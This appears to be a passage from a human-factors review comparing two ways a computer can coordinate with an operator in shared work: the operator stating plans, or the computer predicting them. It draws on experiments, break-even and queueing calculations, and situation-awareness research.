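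Cummings (2004) found a similar burden among people supervising the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile in flight. They communicated by instant message, and managing the messages became a secondary task that itself needed support. Cummings suggested that supporting this task might reduce the need to automate the main one.

### Deciding who does what

Stating a plan involves thinking about how to divide the tasks. Kaber and Riley measured a burden of this sort in *Adaptive Automation of a Dynamic Control Task Based on Workload Assessment*. Their participants eliminated targets moving towards the centre of a radar display, either manually or with automation that helped choose the targets and then eliminated them. They also watched a gauge and corrected its pointer when it left the acceptable range. Missed deviations served as a measure of workload, since a person with less attention to spare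 would miss more of them.

Kaber and Riley tested six students, after using four others in a pilot study to set a limit on how far gauge performance could fall. When a participant's performance fell more than 20 percent below the level reached in training, the computer beeped three times and displayed a message to use automation. When performance recovered, the computer displayed a message to return to manual control. One group had to obey these messages, while the other could treat them as suggestions.

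Both groups eliminated more targets with automation. Under manual control, the group that had to obey did better than the group that could choose. During automated periods, that group also did better on the gauge, which indicated a lower workload. Kaber and Riley thought that the participants with a choice, who often disagreed with the computer, had spent effort repeatedly questioning whether to automate.

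Kaber and Riley raised another possible explanation for their gauge results. The computer's messages appeared on the same screen as the gauge, so participants who had to obey them had more reason to look there. They may have caught more deviations because they were looking at that screen, rather than because they had more attention to spare. The main test also had only six people, so individual differences could have affected the comparison between groups.

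The experiment is indirect evidence about stating plans, because no participant told the computer what they intended to do. Participants with a choice had to judge who should do the work while they were doing it, which is comparable to forming a plan. They did not have to put the plan into the computer's terms, check that it had arrived or correct it later. A system that depends on messages would add those steps, but it might also spare operators from evaluating advice they disagree with.

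Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, got a different result from 40 participants in a simulated air traffic control task. Participants who received automation worked once with suggestions and once with orders, and a gauge again determined when the computer intervened. During automated periods, they performed better when the computer suggested automation than when it imposed it. Clamann had expected suggestions to be especially burdensome when the automation helped with analysis or decisions, but found no evidence of this. The results don't flatly contradict Kaber and Riley, whose obedient group did better on the main task under manual control, but they make it hard to argue that the burden of having a say in the division of work always outweighs the benefit.

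Changing how work is divided between operator and automation can burden the operator even when they neither state nor decide anything. In *Behavioral, Subjective, and Psychophysiological Correlates of Various Schedules of Short-Cycle Automation*, Hadley, Prinzel and colleagues had nine graduate students perform a tracking task while automation cycled every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. The students tracked most accurately on the 15-second schedule, but they also made their largest errors in the five seconds after returning to manual control on that schedule. They reported a significantly lower workload only on the 60-second schedule. An operator who revises a plan every few seconds may therefore have to recover from each change as well as report it.

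A message can still reduce the total workload if it saves more work than it adds. Morgan, Cook and Corbridge, in *Dynamic Function Allocation for Naval Command and Control*, asked two Royal Navy officers and two people without naval experience to defend a group of ships against 44 simulated threats in half an hour. Participants assigned all the weapons manually in one session and could hand individual threats to the computer in the other. When the officers could do this, their ships took fewer hits, and more of the weapons they assigned manually hit their targets. One novice also benefited. These three participants said that in the manual session they had kept choosing the same weapon because they had no time to consider the others.

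The second novice never handed over a threat. He thought he was coping and could do better than the computer, and his performance was the same in both sessions. Four people are too few for a statistical test, but his case shows a limitation of leaving the message to the operator, since someone who doesn't think they need help won't ask for it. The messages in this study were also orders. An order such as "Take this threat" removes a task at once, while a stated plan such as "I am going to the press" helps only if the computer then does something useful elsewhere.

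### What human teams volunteer

Members of human teams often pass on information before anyone asks for it. Team researchers call this implicit coordination, even when people do it by sending messages. The label is confusing, because the early papers on parallel human-computer systems called dialogue-based communication explicit, and that includes an operator volunteering a plan to a computer.

Experiments with human teams have linked volunteering information to faster work under time pressure and fewer errors under a heavy workload. A common measure of volunteering is the anticipation ratio, the number of messages divided by the number of requests for information. A high ratio means people usually get what they need without having to send a request and wait for a reply.

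Thirteen teams of four people searched nine simulated rooms for coloured blocks and delivered them as quickly as they could, communicating only through a menu of prepared messages. They sent an average of 1.4 messages per block when all the blocks were blue, and 3.4 when they had to deliver five colours in a fixed order. Across the tasks, they volunteered information about ten times as often as they asked questions or gave orders.

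The five fastest teams volunteered more information than the five slowest on the medium and hard tasks. On the hard task, they also sent more messages about the blocks the team still had to deliver. The slowest teams sent more routine status updates on the easy task. This suggests that an operator should use messages to state the next goal and let the computer read the state of the machines from sensors. But the evidence for the difference in messages about goals was fairly weak, because its p-value of 0.039 was above the threshold of 0.017 that the researchers used to allow for several comparisons. Good teams may also communicate differently because they understand the task better, in which case copying their messages would not speed up a slow team.

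People need some idea of what the other party needs to know before they can volunteer the right information. A colleague who has done the same job can often guess what that is. An operator who doesn't know how the computer chooses its tasks may report too much, or leave out a detail that would have changed its choice.

### Making the statement cheaper

One way to make plans easier to state is to agree on them in advance and give them names. In sport, a coach can call out a single word and the players know their positions, their tasks and how much they may improvise. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation* applied this idea to computers through a "playbook" for planning uncrewed aircraft missions. The playbook requires the operator and the computer to share a hierarchical model of the tasks. The operator can call a complete play, or go further down the hierarchy and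 specify some of its parts.

In the sheet metal plant, for example, a play called "rush order" might mean that the operator looks after the press and the drill while the computer handles everything else and postpones routine maintenance. The operator chooses one name from a short list, and that choice gives the computer the goal, the division of work and the priorities. A play reduces the operator's work more when there are more machines. An operator would have to enter 32 points to guide eight robots through four points each, while a suitable play might take one command.

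*A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005) tested this kind of control in a simulated game of capture the flag, where participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Participants used plays, set routes point by point, or had both methods available, and the flexible interface improved the system's performance. In *Intelligent Multi-Unmanned Vehicle Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies (Impact)*, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues (2017) reported that play commands helped operators manage a dozen simulated vehicles defending a base. Their system also planned routes and recommended courses of action, so the result doesn't show how much the plays alone helped.

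Plays move much of the work of stating a plan to an earlier, quieter time, when designers work out the plans and operators learn them. When a situation fits none of the plays, the operator still has to modify one or go back to detailed commands. A larger playbook covers more situations, but it takes longer to learn and to search under pressure.

Speech makes a plan easier to enter because it leaves the hands and eyes free. In command-and-control simulations, people have communicated faster and more accurately by speaking than by handwriting or chat, and reading the message back has made speech somewhat slower but more accurate. In some vehicle-control tasks, though, people have done better with touch, or with touch and speech together, than with speech alone. Spoken words also fade, as Clark and Brennan pointed out, so an operator who wants to check an earlier plan needs a written record.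 Speech may also compete with other work in a noisy plant, or where the operator is already talking to colleagues.

A language model can reduce the work of translation because the operator doesn't need to know the computer's codes or commands. The operator could write, "I'll do the press first, but leave the drill for me if it's still down when I finish." This includes the condition that a machine number would leave out. But if the drill gets worse in the meantime, the computer could reasonably interpret the message as an instruction either to wait for the operator or to step in.

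The operator therefore has more to check with free text. If the interface accepts only ten machine numbers, a mistake can only select one of the nine wrong machines, and the operator can spot it from a single highlighted symbol. A misreading of free text can change the order of the tasks, drop a condition or misidentify a machine, and the operator has to read a full restatement to catch it. The example sentence above has 18 words, which take 27 seconds to type at 40 words a minute or about 7 seconds to say at 150. Reading a 20-word restatement at 240 words a minute takes another 5 seconds. Keying in a machine number might take one second, although it conveys much less.

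Whether natural language lowers the workload thus depends on the whole exchange. A designer who times only the entry will miss the time spent reading and correcting the computer's interpretation. Workload ratings could also mislead the designer, since an operator who stops checking would probably find the system easier to use. One compromise is to have the language model convert the sentence into a known play with a few marked changes, so that the operator can check those without rereading the entire plan.

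### What the operator gets in return

A stated plan can include information that the computer cannot observe. The operator may have just heard from a colleague that a customer has cancelled the order on the press, or may recognise a sound that means the cutter is about to jam. Neither fact appears on the display, so a model that works from display changes and idle costs would predict that the operator will go to the press. Collecting more data from the machines would not fix this prediction, but the operator can correct it with one short message.

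The message also creates a commitment. If the operator keys in "press" and the computer accepts it, they have an agreed division of work, and the operator has a reason to stick to it or announce a change. A prediction gives no such reason, because the operator may not know the computer has made one and breaks no agreement by going to the cutter instead. Stating a plan can therefore make an operator easier to work with, as well as better understood, but it reduces flexibility because each departure from the plan requires another message.

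An agreement can also reduce the messages the computer sends back. Miller (2014), in *Delegation and transparency*, argued that automation can't save people any work if they have to follow everything it does and why. Delegation gives a basis for deciding what the computer should report. If the operator says, "Repair the cutter, and tell me if it will take more than ten minutes," the computer can report only the repairs that will take longer. The operator then knows that no message means the repair should take ten minutes or less, though this may not improve his or her overall awareness of the plant.

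## When does prediction work better than asking?

Stating plans takes an operator a little time for every decision. Relying on the computer's predictions loses time only when one is wrong, but the loss is then usually larger. Which method takes less time overall depends on how long a message takes, how often the predictions are right and how much time a wrong one wastes.

### The break-even point

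Suppose a computer predicts the operator correctly 85 percent of the time, which is about what Revesman's full model achieved. When the computer is wrong, the operator walks to a machine, finds the computer already working on it and turns back, which wastes 12 seconds (a figure invented for illustration). Wrong predictions then waste an average of 1.8 seconds per decision, so prediction saves time over asking if the operator would need more than 1.8 seconds to state a plan for each decision.

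Now suppose that a wrong prediction costs 60 seconds, perhaps because the operator has to stop a machine and start it again. The average cost of prediction rises to 9 seconds per decision, so asking is cheaper unless a message takes longer than that. In general, if *a* is the share of predictions that are right, *C* is the cost of a wrong one and *t* is the time it takes to state a plan, prediction is cheaper when

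t > (1 − a)C

The break-even time for a message varies widely with the other two quantities:

| Share of predictions that are right | Wrong prediction costs 12 seconds | Wrong prediction costs 60 seconds | Wrong prediction costs 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.8 seconds | 24 seconds | 2 minutes |
| 85% | 1.8 seconds | 9 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 95% | 0.6 seconds | 3 seconds | 15 seconds |

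A designer who knows how long a message takes can rearrange the formula to find the accuracy prediction needs, which is anything above 1 − t/C. If an error wastes 60 seconds and the operator can state a plan with a one-second key press, the model has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. If the operator instead speaks a sentence that takes 7 seconds to say and 5 to check, the threshold is 80 percent. Typing and checking the same sentence takes 32 seconds, which lowers the threshold to 47 percent. A model as accurate as Revesman's would work better than either the spoken or the typed sentence, but worse than the key press.

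This comparison favors the key press too much if *t* covers only the time at the keyboard. An operator may spend eight seconds deciding on a plan they could otherwise have left open, and one second entering it. The message then takes nine seconds, and neither method has an advantage.

Andes and Rouse (1992) described the same trade-off in words in *Specification of Adaptive Aiding Systems*, a report for the US Naval Air Warfare Center. Perfect predictions would make messages unnecessary. As predictions become less certain, more tasks "slip through the cracks" or receive attention from both parties, and the operator has to send more messages to check or calibrate the model. Beyond some level of uncertainty, the best policy is to rely entirely on messages.

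They also noted that the overhead of messages can exceed the benefit of the computer's help. A third option is therefore for the computer to work without knowing the operator's plans. Suppose that an uninformed computer would get in the operator's way in half of all decisions, again for 60 seconds each time. Without communication, the operator would lose an average of 30 seconds per decision. Prediction at 85 percent accuracy or a five-second message would be a large improvement, but a 40-second message would lose more time than not communicating.

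### When the statement is wrong

The formula so far assumes that a stated plan is always right. In practice, the operator may press the wrong key, the computer may misinterpret a sentence, or the operator may change course without sending a correction. If a statement is wrong with probability *s* when the computer acts on it, and the mistake costs as much as a wrong prediction, prediction is cheaper when

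t > (1 − a − s)C

If predictions are 85 percent accurate and each error takes 60 seconds, the break-even time for a message falls from 9 seconds to 6 when 5 percent of statements are wrong. If more than 15 percent are wrong, prediction takes less time on average even when sending a message takes none. Such a rate is plausible, since in the earlier example of a five-minute repair, with urgent failures arriving every 20 minutes on average, the operator had a 22 percent chance of having to change plan before finishing.

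An operator who always sends a correction avoids most of these errors but sends more messages. With a 22 percent chance of one correction, each plan takes an average of 1.22 messages, so the break-even time is 9 / 1.22, or about 7.4 seconds.

The two kinds of error also have different causes, so *a* and *s* can change when conditions do. If the display shows that a third machine has failed, a computer with an operator model can revise its prediction at once, while a stated plan stays wrong until the operator corrects it. The model doesn't have this advantage if the operator changes plan because of a phone call. Prediction therefore works best when most of the operator's reasons for acting come from the plant and the computer can observe the same plant.

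### Why the average cost can mislead

Messages and predictions can take the same time on average and still cause different delays. A message takes about the same time each time, while prediction usually takes none but occasionally takes a lot. When work is waiting in a queue, one long interruption delays everything behind it.

Queueing theory gives the size of this effect. If tasks arrive at random and one person handles them in order, the average time a task waits before the person starts on it is

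λE[S²] / (2(1 − λE[S]))

Here λ is the arrival rate and *S* is the time the person spends on a task. E[S] is the average of *S*, and E[S²] is the average of its square. Occasional long tasks increase E[S²] sharply.

Suppose a repair takes 10 seconds and a machine fails every 30 seconds on average. With a nine-second message, every task takes 19 seconds. With prediction, 85 percent of tasks take 10 seconds and 15 percent take 70, which also averages 19. But tasks wait an average of 16 seconds when the operator sends messages and 37 seconds when the computer predicts. The average time from failure to repair would be the same for both methods if a message took about 12.5 seconds, well over the nine seconds at which average task times are equal.

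The difference shrinks when tasks are long compared with the time lost to an error. If a repair takes four minutes, an occasional extra minute hardly changes the queue. Greenstein thought messages would be most burdensome for short, frequent tasks, but an occasional bad prediction also causes the most disruption in those tasks.

### How a modest model can help

The break-even formula treats every wrong prediction as equally harmful. This makes sense with two failed machines, because a computer that predicts the wrong machine will go to the same one as the operator. With more failed machines, the computer can predict wrongly and still go to a different machine from the operator.

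Suppose that five machines have failed and the operator is about to choose one. A computer that chooses at random picks the same machine as the operator 20 percent of the time. Another computer predicts the operator's choice with a model that is right only 60 percent of the time, then chooses at random among the other four machines. It collides with the operator only when the prediction is wrong, and then one time in four, so the probability of a collision is 0.4 × 1/4, or 10 percent, half that of the first computer. With *n* machines and a model of accuracy *a*, the probability is (1 − *a*)/(*n* − 1), so the model helps whenever *a* is above 1/*n*, the accuracy of a pure guess.

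The break-even time is lower when more machines have failed. With 85 percent accuracy and a 60-second collision, the average time lost to prediction is 2.25 seconds per decision with five failed machines and 9 seconds with two. An operator with more machines to choose from is usually harder to predict, which partly offsets this advantage.

The main evidence on how message time, predictive validity and the computer's allocation strategy interact comes from simulations by Greenstein and Revesman, in which all three mattered. They found that a model with "only modest predictive validity" could improve the system's performance, and considered this perhaps their most interesting finding. They concluded that designers who want the computer to predict the operator need not build a complex model that covers every aspect of human performance.

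The calculation with five machines suggests one reason for this result. Another is that people and computers often have the same priorities. If both always go to the most expensive machine, they collide far more often than two parties choosing at random. A designer could prevent many of those collisions with a crude model of the operator, such as a rule that the operator will go to the most expensive machine. A better model would then have fewer collisions left to prevent, so early gains in accuracy might help more than later ones.

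It is less obvious why the allocation strategy should matter as much as the model. Suppose that four machines have failed, and the computer has estimated where the operator will go. It gets the full value of a repair if it has the machine to itself and nothing if the operator is also there:

| Machine | Value of repairing it | Chance that the operator goes there | Computer's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
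| Press | 10 | 50% | 5.0 |
| Cutter | 8 | 30% | 5.6 |
| Drill | 7 | 15% | 5.95 |
| Saw | 4 | 5% | 3.8 |

A computer that ignores the model takes the press. One that avoids only the operator's most likely choice takes the cutter. One that only minimizes the chance of a collision takes the saw, the worst result of the four. The best choice is the drill, which the computer finds only by weighing the value of each repair against the chance of a collision. All three computers that use the model have the same predictions, so their results differ only because of their strategies, and a more accurate model would do little for a computer that always takes the saw.

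Simulations let researchers vary accuracy and message time one at a time, which is difficult with people. Greenstein and Revesman recommended them as an efficient way to find the right mix of prediction and messages for a particular situation. But unless the researcher programs these effects, a simulated operator does not lose track of the plant while composing a message, forget to send a correction or become wary after several collisions. Omitting the first two effects would make messages look better than they are, and omitting the third would do the same for prediction. Simulations can therefore identify which quantities matter, but finding the break-even point for real operators requires experiments with people.

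### Experiments with a shared plant

In Revesman's third experiment, performance was better when the computer used the operator model than when it ignored it. Revesman and Greenstein tested the two-stage model with people and a computer working in parallel, and reported the human's and the computer's performance separately. The model significantly improved the human's performance without degrading the computer's. This fits the idea that the computer avoided wasted effort. If it had left all the valuable repairs to the person, the person would have done better and the computer worse, with no gain for the plant.

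The experiment is a fairly good test of the value of using the model, because the computer worked alongside a person in both conditions. But it does not show how much of that value came from the model's detail. A computer following the crude rule about expensive machines might have achieved some of the improvement, and a third condition using that rule would have measured the difference.

The experiment also did not test dialogue. If a decision takes 30 seconds with an uninformed computer and 9 with prediction, the model is a large improvement. An operator who could state a plan in three seconds would do better still, but the experiment would not show this.

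Greenstein and colleagues compared model-based and explicit communication for dynamic task allocation in an empirical study published in 1986. The paper's index record has no abstract and doesn't include the number of participants, the measures, or which method did better.

Even a clear result from one experiment would apply only to similar conditions. Suppose a message takes three seconds, a model is right 85 percent of the time and each error wastes 12 seconds. Prediction should then waste an average of 1.8 seconds per decision, less than the 3 seconds needed for a message. If each error wasted 60 seconds instead, with everything else unchanged, the average would rise to 9 seconds and the message would be faster. To apply the result to another plant, a designer would need to know the message time, the model's accuracy, the time lost to each error and the number of tasks usually waiting.

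### Giving a robot orders

Later experiments replaced the simulated plant with robots and conversational interfaces. In *Improved Human-Robot Team Performance Using Chaski, A Human-Inspired Plan Execution System* (2011), Shah, Wiken and colleagues compared a robot that chose its own tasks with one that waited for spoken commands. Participants who worked with the first robot spent 85 percent less time idle. The set-up makes it hard to interpret this result as strong support for prediction.

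Sixteen people each worked with a robot called Nexi to build three structures from blocks. Each person started with the blocks for the bases, and the remaining pieces were in six bags on the floor. Only the person could build, but either could fetch a bag. Fetching one took a person 15 to 30 seconds and the robot 65 to 120. The rules limited how many bags the person could collect, so the robot had to bring at least three.

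For eight participants, a program called Chaski controlled the robot. Chaski starts with a shared plan, which lists the activities, who can do each one, the order they must follow and the shortest and longest time each should take. Before the work begins, it converts the possible assignments and schedules into a compact form it can search quickly. It chooses each of the robot's activities just before the robot starts it, prioritizing choices that reduce the person's idle time. The other eight participants told the robot which bag to fetch, using commands such as "Nexi, bring me the Blue Squares."

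Each participant did the task twice. Those who worked with Chaski were idle for an average of 5 seconds in the first trial and 8 in the second, compared with 45 and 43 seconds for those who gave commands. The differences were statistically significant. The Chaski group also finished sooner, in 13.6 and 11.2 minutes compared with 15.4 and 12.1, but these differences were not significant. Completion times varied a good deal within each group, and with only eight people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

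The 85 percent reduction in idle time amounted to only about 38 seconds in a task that took the command group nearly 14 minutes on average, or a little under 5 percent of their time. Shah and colleagues counted participants as idle only when they were watching the robot without handling building materials. Someone who gave a command while building was not counted as idle, so this measure would not capture all the effort of communicating.

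The command group probably waited mainly because participants had to plan for the robot as well as for themselves, and had to remember to give commands early enough. The robot took at least 65 seconds to bring a bag, so a participant who asked only when the pieces were needed could wait a minute or more. One participant wrote that the fluency of the teamwork "largely depended on my foresight and ability to multi-task". Speaking probably added little to the wait, since a command takes perhaps two seconds and each participant had to give only a handful.

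However, both groups told the robot whenever they started or finished an activity, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of communication. Chaski relied on these messages and, as Shah and colleagues acknowledged, did not interpret the person's intent. Its duration ranges are at most a very simple model of the operator. They can indicate roughly when someone will finish a base, but Chaski learned what that person was doing from a message. The main difference between the groups was who chose the robot's next task. Shah and colleagues called the Chaski group "implicit" in the sense used by team researchers, which allows for messages.

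Two features of the set-up also removed some of the usual drawbacks of dialogue. Chaski could not revise its plan if participants changed their minds, so they had to carry out any activity they announced, and their statements could not go out of date. The researchers could also bypass the speech recognition software when it made an error. The result suggests that short status messages, combined with a computer that decides for itself, reduced waiting more than commands did. It is stronger evidence for using stated information well than for doing without it.

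The ratings of the robot are weaker evidence. Participants in the Chaski group agreed more strongly that Nexi was trustworthy (p = 0.02), but that was the only significant difference among 17 statements. Testing that many statements at the usual 5 percent threshold would produce almost one false positive on average. The groups did not differ significantly on a closely related statement about trusting Nexi to do the right thing at the right time.

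### Letting people talk freely

Restricting what people can tell a computer seems to hurt performance in at least some tasks. In *The effects of communication modes on performance and discourse organization* (2002), Bubb-Lewis and Scerbo tested this with a simulated adaptive interface that gave participants the impression of a computer that could talk, listen and help them solve problems. The four modes of communication ranged from free conversation to none, and performance fell as the restrictions increased. The largest differences were between participants who could communicate freely and those who faced restrictions or could not communicate at all.

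The main measure was tasks completed per minute, which is more informative here than accuracy because it includes the time participants spent talking. The participants who talked were also more verbose, but they still finished more tasks, so their conversations must have saved more time than they took. In the break-even calculation, this means the value of the information was higher than *t*.

The advantage appeared only on the simple tasks, with no difference on the complex ones. This is surprising, since an operator usually has more to explain when a task is complex. Perhaps participants completed so few complex tasks per minute that any difference would have been hard to detect, or perhaps the longer explanations took up the time they saved. The result gives little support to the idea that people should state their plans for difficult work and let the computer predict the routine part.

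The study comes closer than the Chaski experiment to isolating communication, because the researchers directly varied the restrictions on it. But the computer also took more control as the restrictions increased, and either change could have slowed participants down. Communication went both ways, so some of the benefit may have come from what the computer told participants. The computer also didn't necessarily have a good operator model when communication was removed. That mode therefore shows what can happen when operators lose the chance to explain, rather than when predictions that are right 85 percent of the time replace their explanations.

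Another experiment found that more dialogue could be better than less, even when it delayed action. Azhar and Sklar (2016), in *A study measuring the impact of shared decision making*, had 60 people play a treasure hunt with two robots. Each team of a person and a robot earned points for finding and correctly identifying items in an arena. One robot obeyed the person's commands. With the other, the two had to agree on what the robot would do before it acted.

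The second robot used *computational argumentation*, a formal method for working out which conclusions a set of facts and rules supports, to reach agreement with the person. It kept its own beliefs separate from its beliefs about the person, which it drew only from what the person had said. When the two conflicted, the robot could discuss the disagreement and give its reasons. For instance, a robot that knows of a fire on its route can tell the person about it, whereas one that only takes commands can do little more than report that it failed to arrive.

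The teams that had to agree performed significantly better, and participants preferred working that way. Every participant used both robots, so individual differences are less of a concern than in the other two studies. But the experiment compared two forms of dialogue and did not involve predicting anyone's behaviour. It also changed both the exchange of information and the right to decide, so it does not show which change caused the improvement.

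In both robot experiments, step-by-step commands did worse than the alternative. Such commands are a poor example of dialogue because they make the person plan the computer's work as well as their own, and they keep the computer from using the information it has. A designer who compares a predictive system only with commands is therefore likely to overestimate the value of prediction. A harder test is to compare it with the kind of dialogue used in the sheet metal plant, where the operator briefly states what they are doing and the computer works out the rest of the division of work.

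### Tasks that suit prediction

How accurate a model can be depends on the task as well as the method. Andes and Rouse proposed as a design principle that the more structured a task is, the more accurately a computer can infer what the operator is doing, has noticed and intends. Prediction may be less useful for tasks that leave a lot to the operator's discretion. A shutdown procedure, for example, has one correct next step, so a computer that has tracked the earlier steps can predict it without a message from the operator. But an operator rearranging the day's production after a cancelled order may have several good options, and reasons for choosing among them that don't appear on any display.

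Measurements of the operator can supply some of the information a model lacks. Andes and Rouse cited an experiment by Morris, Rouse and Frey in which people searched for targets. The average time people took to detect a target after it appeared began to rise about 20 seconds before they missed any. A computer could use this rise as an early sign that the operator needs help, without interrupting to ask. The rise does not indicate which task the operator will do next, so it is more useful for deciding when to step in than for choosing between the press and the cutter.

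Researchers have measured few of the quantities that a designer would need to apply these principles. Andes and Rouse thought that experiments could not realistically cover every combination of task, operator and method, so they studied how designers make the decision instead. They asked designers to specify computer aids for a 42-event fighter aircraft mission. Each designer was highly consistent, but designers differed substantially in what they chose and in the information they used to choose it. Without agreed figures for accuracy or message time, experienced people can design different systems for the same mission.

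Measuring only overall accuracy would not reveal such differences. Suppose a model is right 95 percent of the time in routine work, which makes up 80 percent of decisions, and 45 percent of the time in the rest. Its overall accuracy is again 85 percent. If each error loses 60 seconds and each message takes 6, messages seem better overall, because prediction loses an average of 9 seconds per decision. But prediction loses an average of only 3 seconds in routine work, compared with 33 seconds elsewhere. A designer who measured the two kinds of work separately would use prediction for the routine decisions and messages for the others, which would reduce the average time lost to 3.6 seconds.

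## What does each way do to situation awareness?

Stating a plan and being predicted can take the same amount of an operator's time but leave the operator knowing different things. An operator who has spent nine seconds stating a plan knows that the computer will stay away from the press, while one who has lost nine seconds to a bad prediction may not even know that the computer makes predictions. If the computer then fails and the operator has to take over all its repairs, the operator's knowledge of the plant and the computer's unfinished work may matter more than the nine seconds.

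### Three kinds of awareness

In a parallel human-computer system, it helps to separate three things that people may mean by awareness:

- **Process awareness** is the operator's understanding of the plant, such as which machines have failed and how urgent each failure is.
- **Automation awareness** is the operator's understanding of what the computer is doing and will do next.
- **The computer's information about the operator** covers what he or she has noticed, is doing and plans to do.

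Most research on situation awareness has treated it as something only people have. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that a machine working as a teammate also needs it. An operator model supplies part of the machine's awareness, and sensors can add to it. For example, *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) describes manufacturing studies in which workers' gaze patterns correlated strongly with standard measures of their awareness.

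Silent prediction gives the computer more information about the operator, but the operator doesn't necessarily learn anything. In the earlier two-machine example, the computer calculated that the operator had probably noticed the cutter but not the press, so it took the press. This helped production, but the operator could finish repairing the cutter without ever learning that the press had failed. If the press fails three times in a morning and the computer repairs it each time, the operator has no reason to suspect a worn part. The model tends to send the computer to failures that the operator has missed, so the operator may see fewer of them as the model improves.

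A stated plan gives the computer similar information, and the operator knows that the computer has it. That knowledge slightly improves the operator's automation awareness, but it doesn't help them predict which of the other machines the computer will choose.

The difference also affects *shared situation awareness*, which Endsley, as Gao and colleagues describe her account, defines as awareness of the information that team members need in common. For instance, the operator and the computer both need to know who is going to which machine, but the operator doesn't need to follow each step of the computer's repair. In a rival account, distributed situation awareness, team members need compatible but not necessarily identical pictures of the situation, and should exchange only what the others can use.

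A correct silent prediction falls short on either account. The operator and the computer both have the information that the operator is going to the cutter, but the operator doesn't know that the computer has it. An operator who has noticed that both machines have failed may therefore rush the work on the cutter to get to the press, which the computer has already repaired.

### Does stating a plan keep the operator engaged?

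To state a plan, the operator has to look over the plant and choose what to do, and may notice a failure they had missed. Putting the choice into words also makes the division of work clearer. Research on human crews gives some support for this. *Adaptive Automation* (O'Hara and Higgins, 2020), a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes a study of nuclear plant crews in simulated emergencies. Crews performed better when members spoke up about changes they had seen and confirmed messages more thoroughly.

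However, a colleague who hears a plan can point out that the drill has also failed. If a computer accepts the word "press" without replying, the operator benefits only from having thought about the choice.

The opposing argument is that composing a message takes attention away from the plant. Suppose that machines fail at random, once every 30 seconds on average, and the operator cannot watch them while typing. If a plan takes 27 seconds to type, there is a 59 percent chance that at least one machine will fail during that time. With a one-second key press, the chance is about 3 percent. The operator may notice the failure afterwards, but by then the plan may be out of date.

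O'Hara and Higgins also described an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (2012) in which professional pilots flew simulated flights using a flight management system, the computer into which pilots enter a route and other instructions. One version of the system had an easy interface and the other a clumsy one. The interface made no difference to the pilots' situation awareness in routine conditions, but the clumsy one reduced it when they had to perform an unexpected task.

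This experiment is useful evidence for dialogue because the participants were professionals who had to enter their intentions into a computer. But both interfaces required this, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been more aware of the situation without entering anything. It does suggest that a designer who tests an interface only in routine work could miss its effect on awareness.

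### Does prediction leave the operator passive?

Under model-based communication, the operator can keep watching the plant. But an operator who doesn't have to explain or coordinate anything may stop following what the computer does. This is part of a wider concern about *active* decision makers, who work out what to do, and *passive* ones, who watch or accept what a computer has decided.

Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, studied people who used an expert system for a navigation task. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the system failed. The amount of awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the system was working. Endsley and Kiris thought the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause.

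The nuclear review includes a similar result from a simulated reactor shutdown. Jou, Yenn and Yang (2011) tested graduate students at five levels of automation, which differed in how much of the time the system was fully automatic. Higher levels generally improved performance and reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness.

Periodically taking over an automated task may help people notice when the automation fails. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) had people track a target and manage fuel in a flight simulation while automation monitored the engines. Some participants periodically took over the engine monitoring, while for others it stayed automatic throughout. Participants were about 66 percent better at detecting a later automation failure after a period of monitoring the engines themselves. O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation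 helps people manage failures, so they considered the support limited.

These experiments are mainly evidence against letting the computer do most of the work, however it learns what the operator intends. They are weaker evidence against prediction itself. In the sheet metal plant, an operator whose actions the computer predicts still chooses which machine to repair and does the work, and is passive only about the machines that the computer repairs. An operator who states a plan is in much the same position, since keying in "press" does not involve deciding what happens to the drill.

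Prediction creates a risk if the computer learns that the operator tends to neglect one machine and therefore always repairs it itself. The operator then gets no practice with that machine and has less reason to look at it. A designer could reduce this risk by having the computer occasionally leave the machine to the operator, though this would lower production somewhat.

### Why less work need not mean more awareness

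The time an operator saves on messages does not always become attention to the plant. Kaber, Riley and colleagues (2001), in *On the Design of Adaptive Automation for Complex Systems*, explained why workload and situation awareness do not simply trade off. Awareness can fall when an operator is too busy to take in new information, or has so little to do that they lose interest and stop checking. Between these extremes, workload and awareness can vary independently.

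For example, two operators may work equally hard, but one has a display that puts failed machines at the top of the screen while the other has to search through a list. The first will probably know more about the plant. A third operator may know more than either by working harder and checking every machine in turn.

Situation awareness and workload can depend on different design decisions. In an experiment by Kaber and Endsley (2003), which O'Hara and Higgins also reviewed, students eliminated moving targets while doing a second monitoring task, and control passed between them and the automation on a fixed schedule. Their situation awareness depended mainly on the level of automation and was higher at intermediate levels. Their workload depended mainly on the switching of control.

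Prediction spares the operator some messages, but whether this improves awareness may depend on how busy the operator is. An overloaded operator may use the time saved to watch the plant. An operator who already had time to spare may become less attentive, and a short message every few minutes might even help them.

### What adaptive automation experiments have measured

Researchers usually measure situation awareness in one of two ways. With the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), they pause the task and ask people factual questions, such as which machines are down. With the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate the situation and their own understanding of it after the task. In a direct comparison, SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART was more closely related to their confidence, which can be high even when they are wrong.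 However, pausing for SAGAT can disrupt the task, especially if the task lasts only a few seconds.

O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation improved situation awareness in some experiments but not in others. They suggested that awareness may improve when the person and the automation share a task, and may fall for tasks that the automation does separately. But they had trouble interpreting the results because many studies did not specify whether they measured awareness of the overall system, the automation, or both.

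An overall situation awareness score can mislead anyone choosing between dialogue and prediction, because it can hide opposite effects on two kinds of awareness. Suppose that, compared with dialogue, prediction raises an operator's process awareness from 60 to 80 percent of questions correct but lowers their automation awareness from 70 to 50 percent. A test with equal numbers of both kinds of question would average 65 percent for each method.

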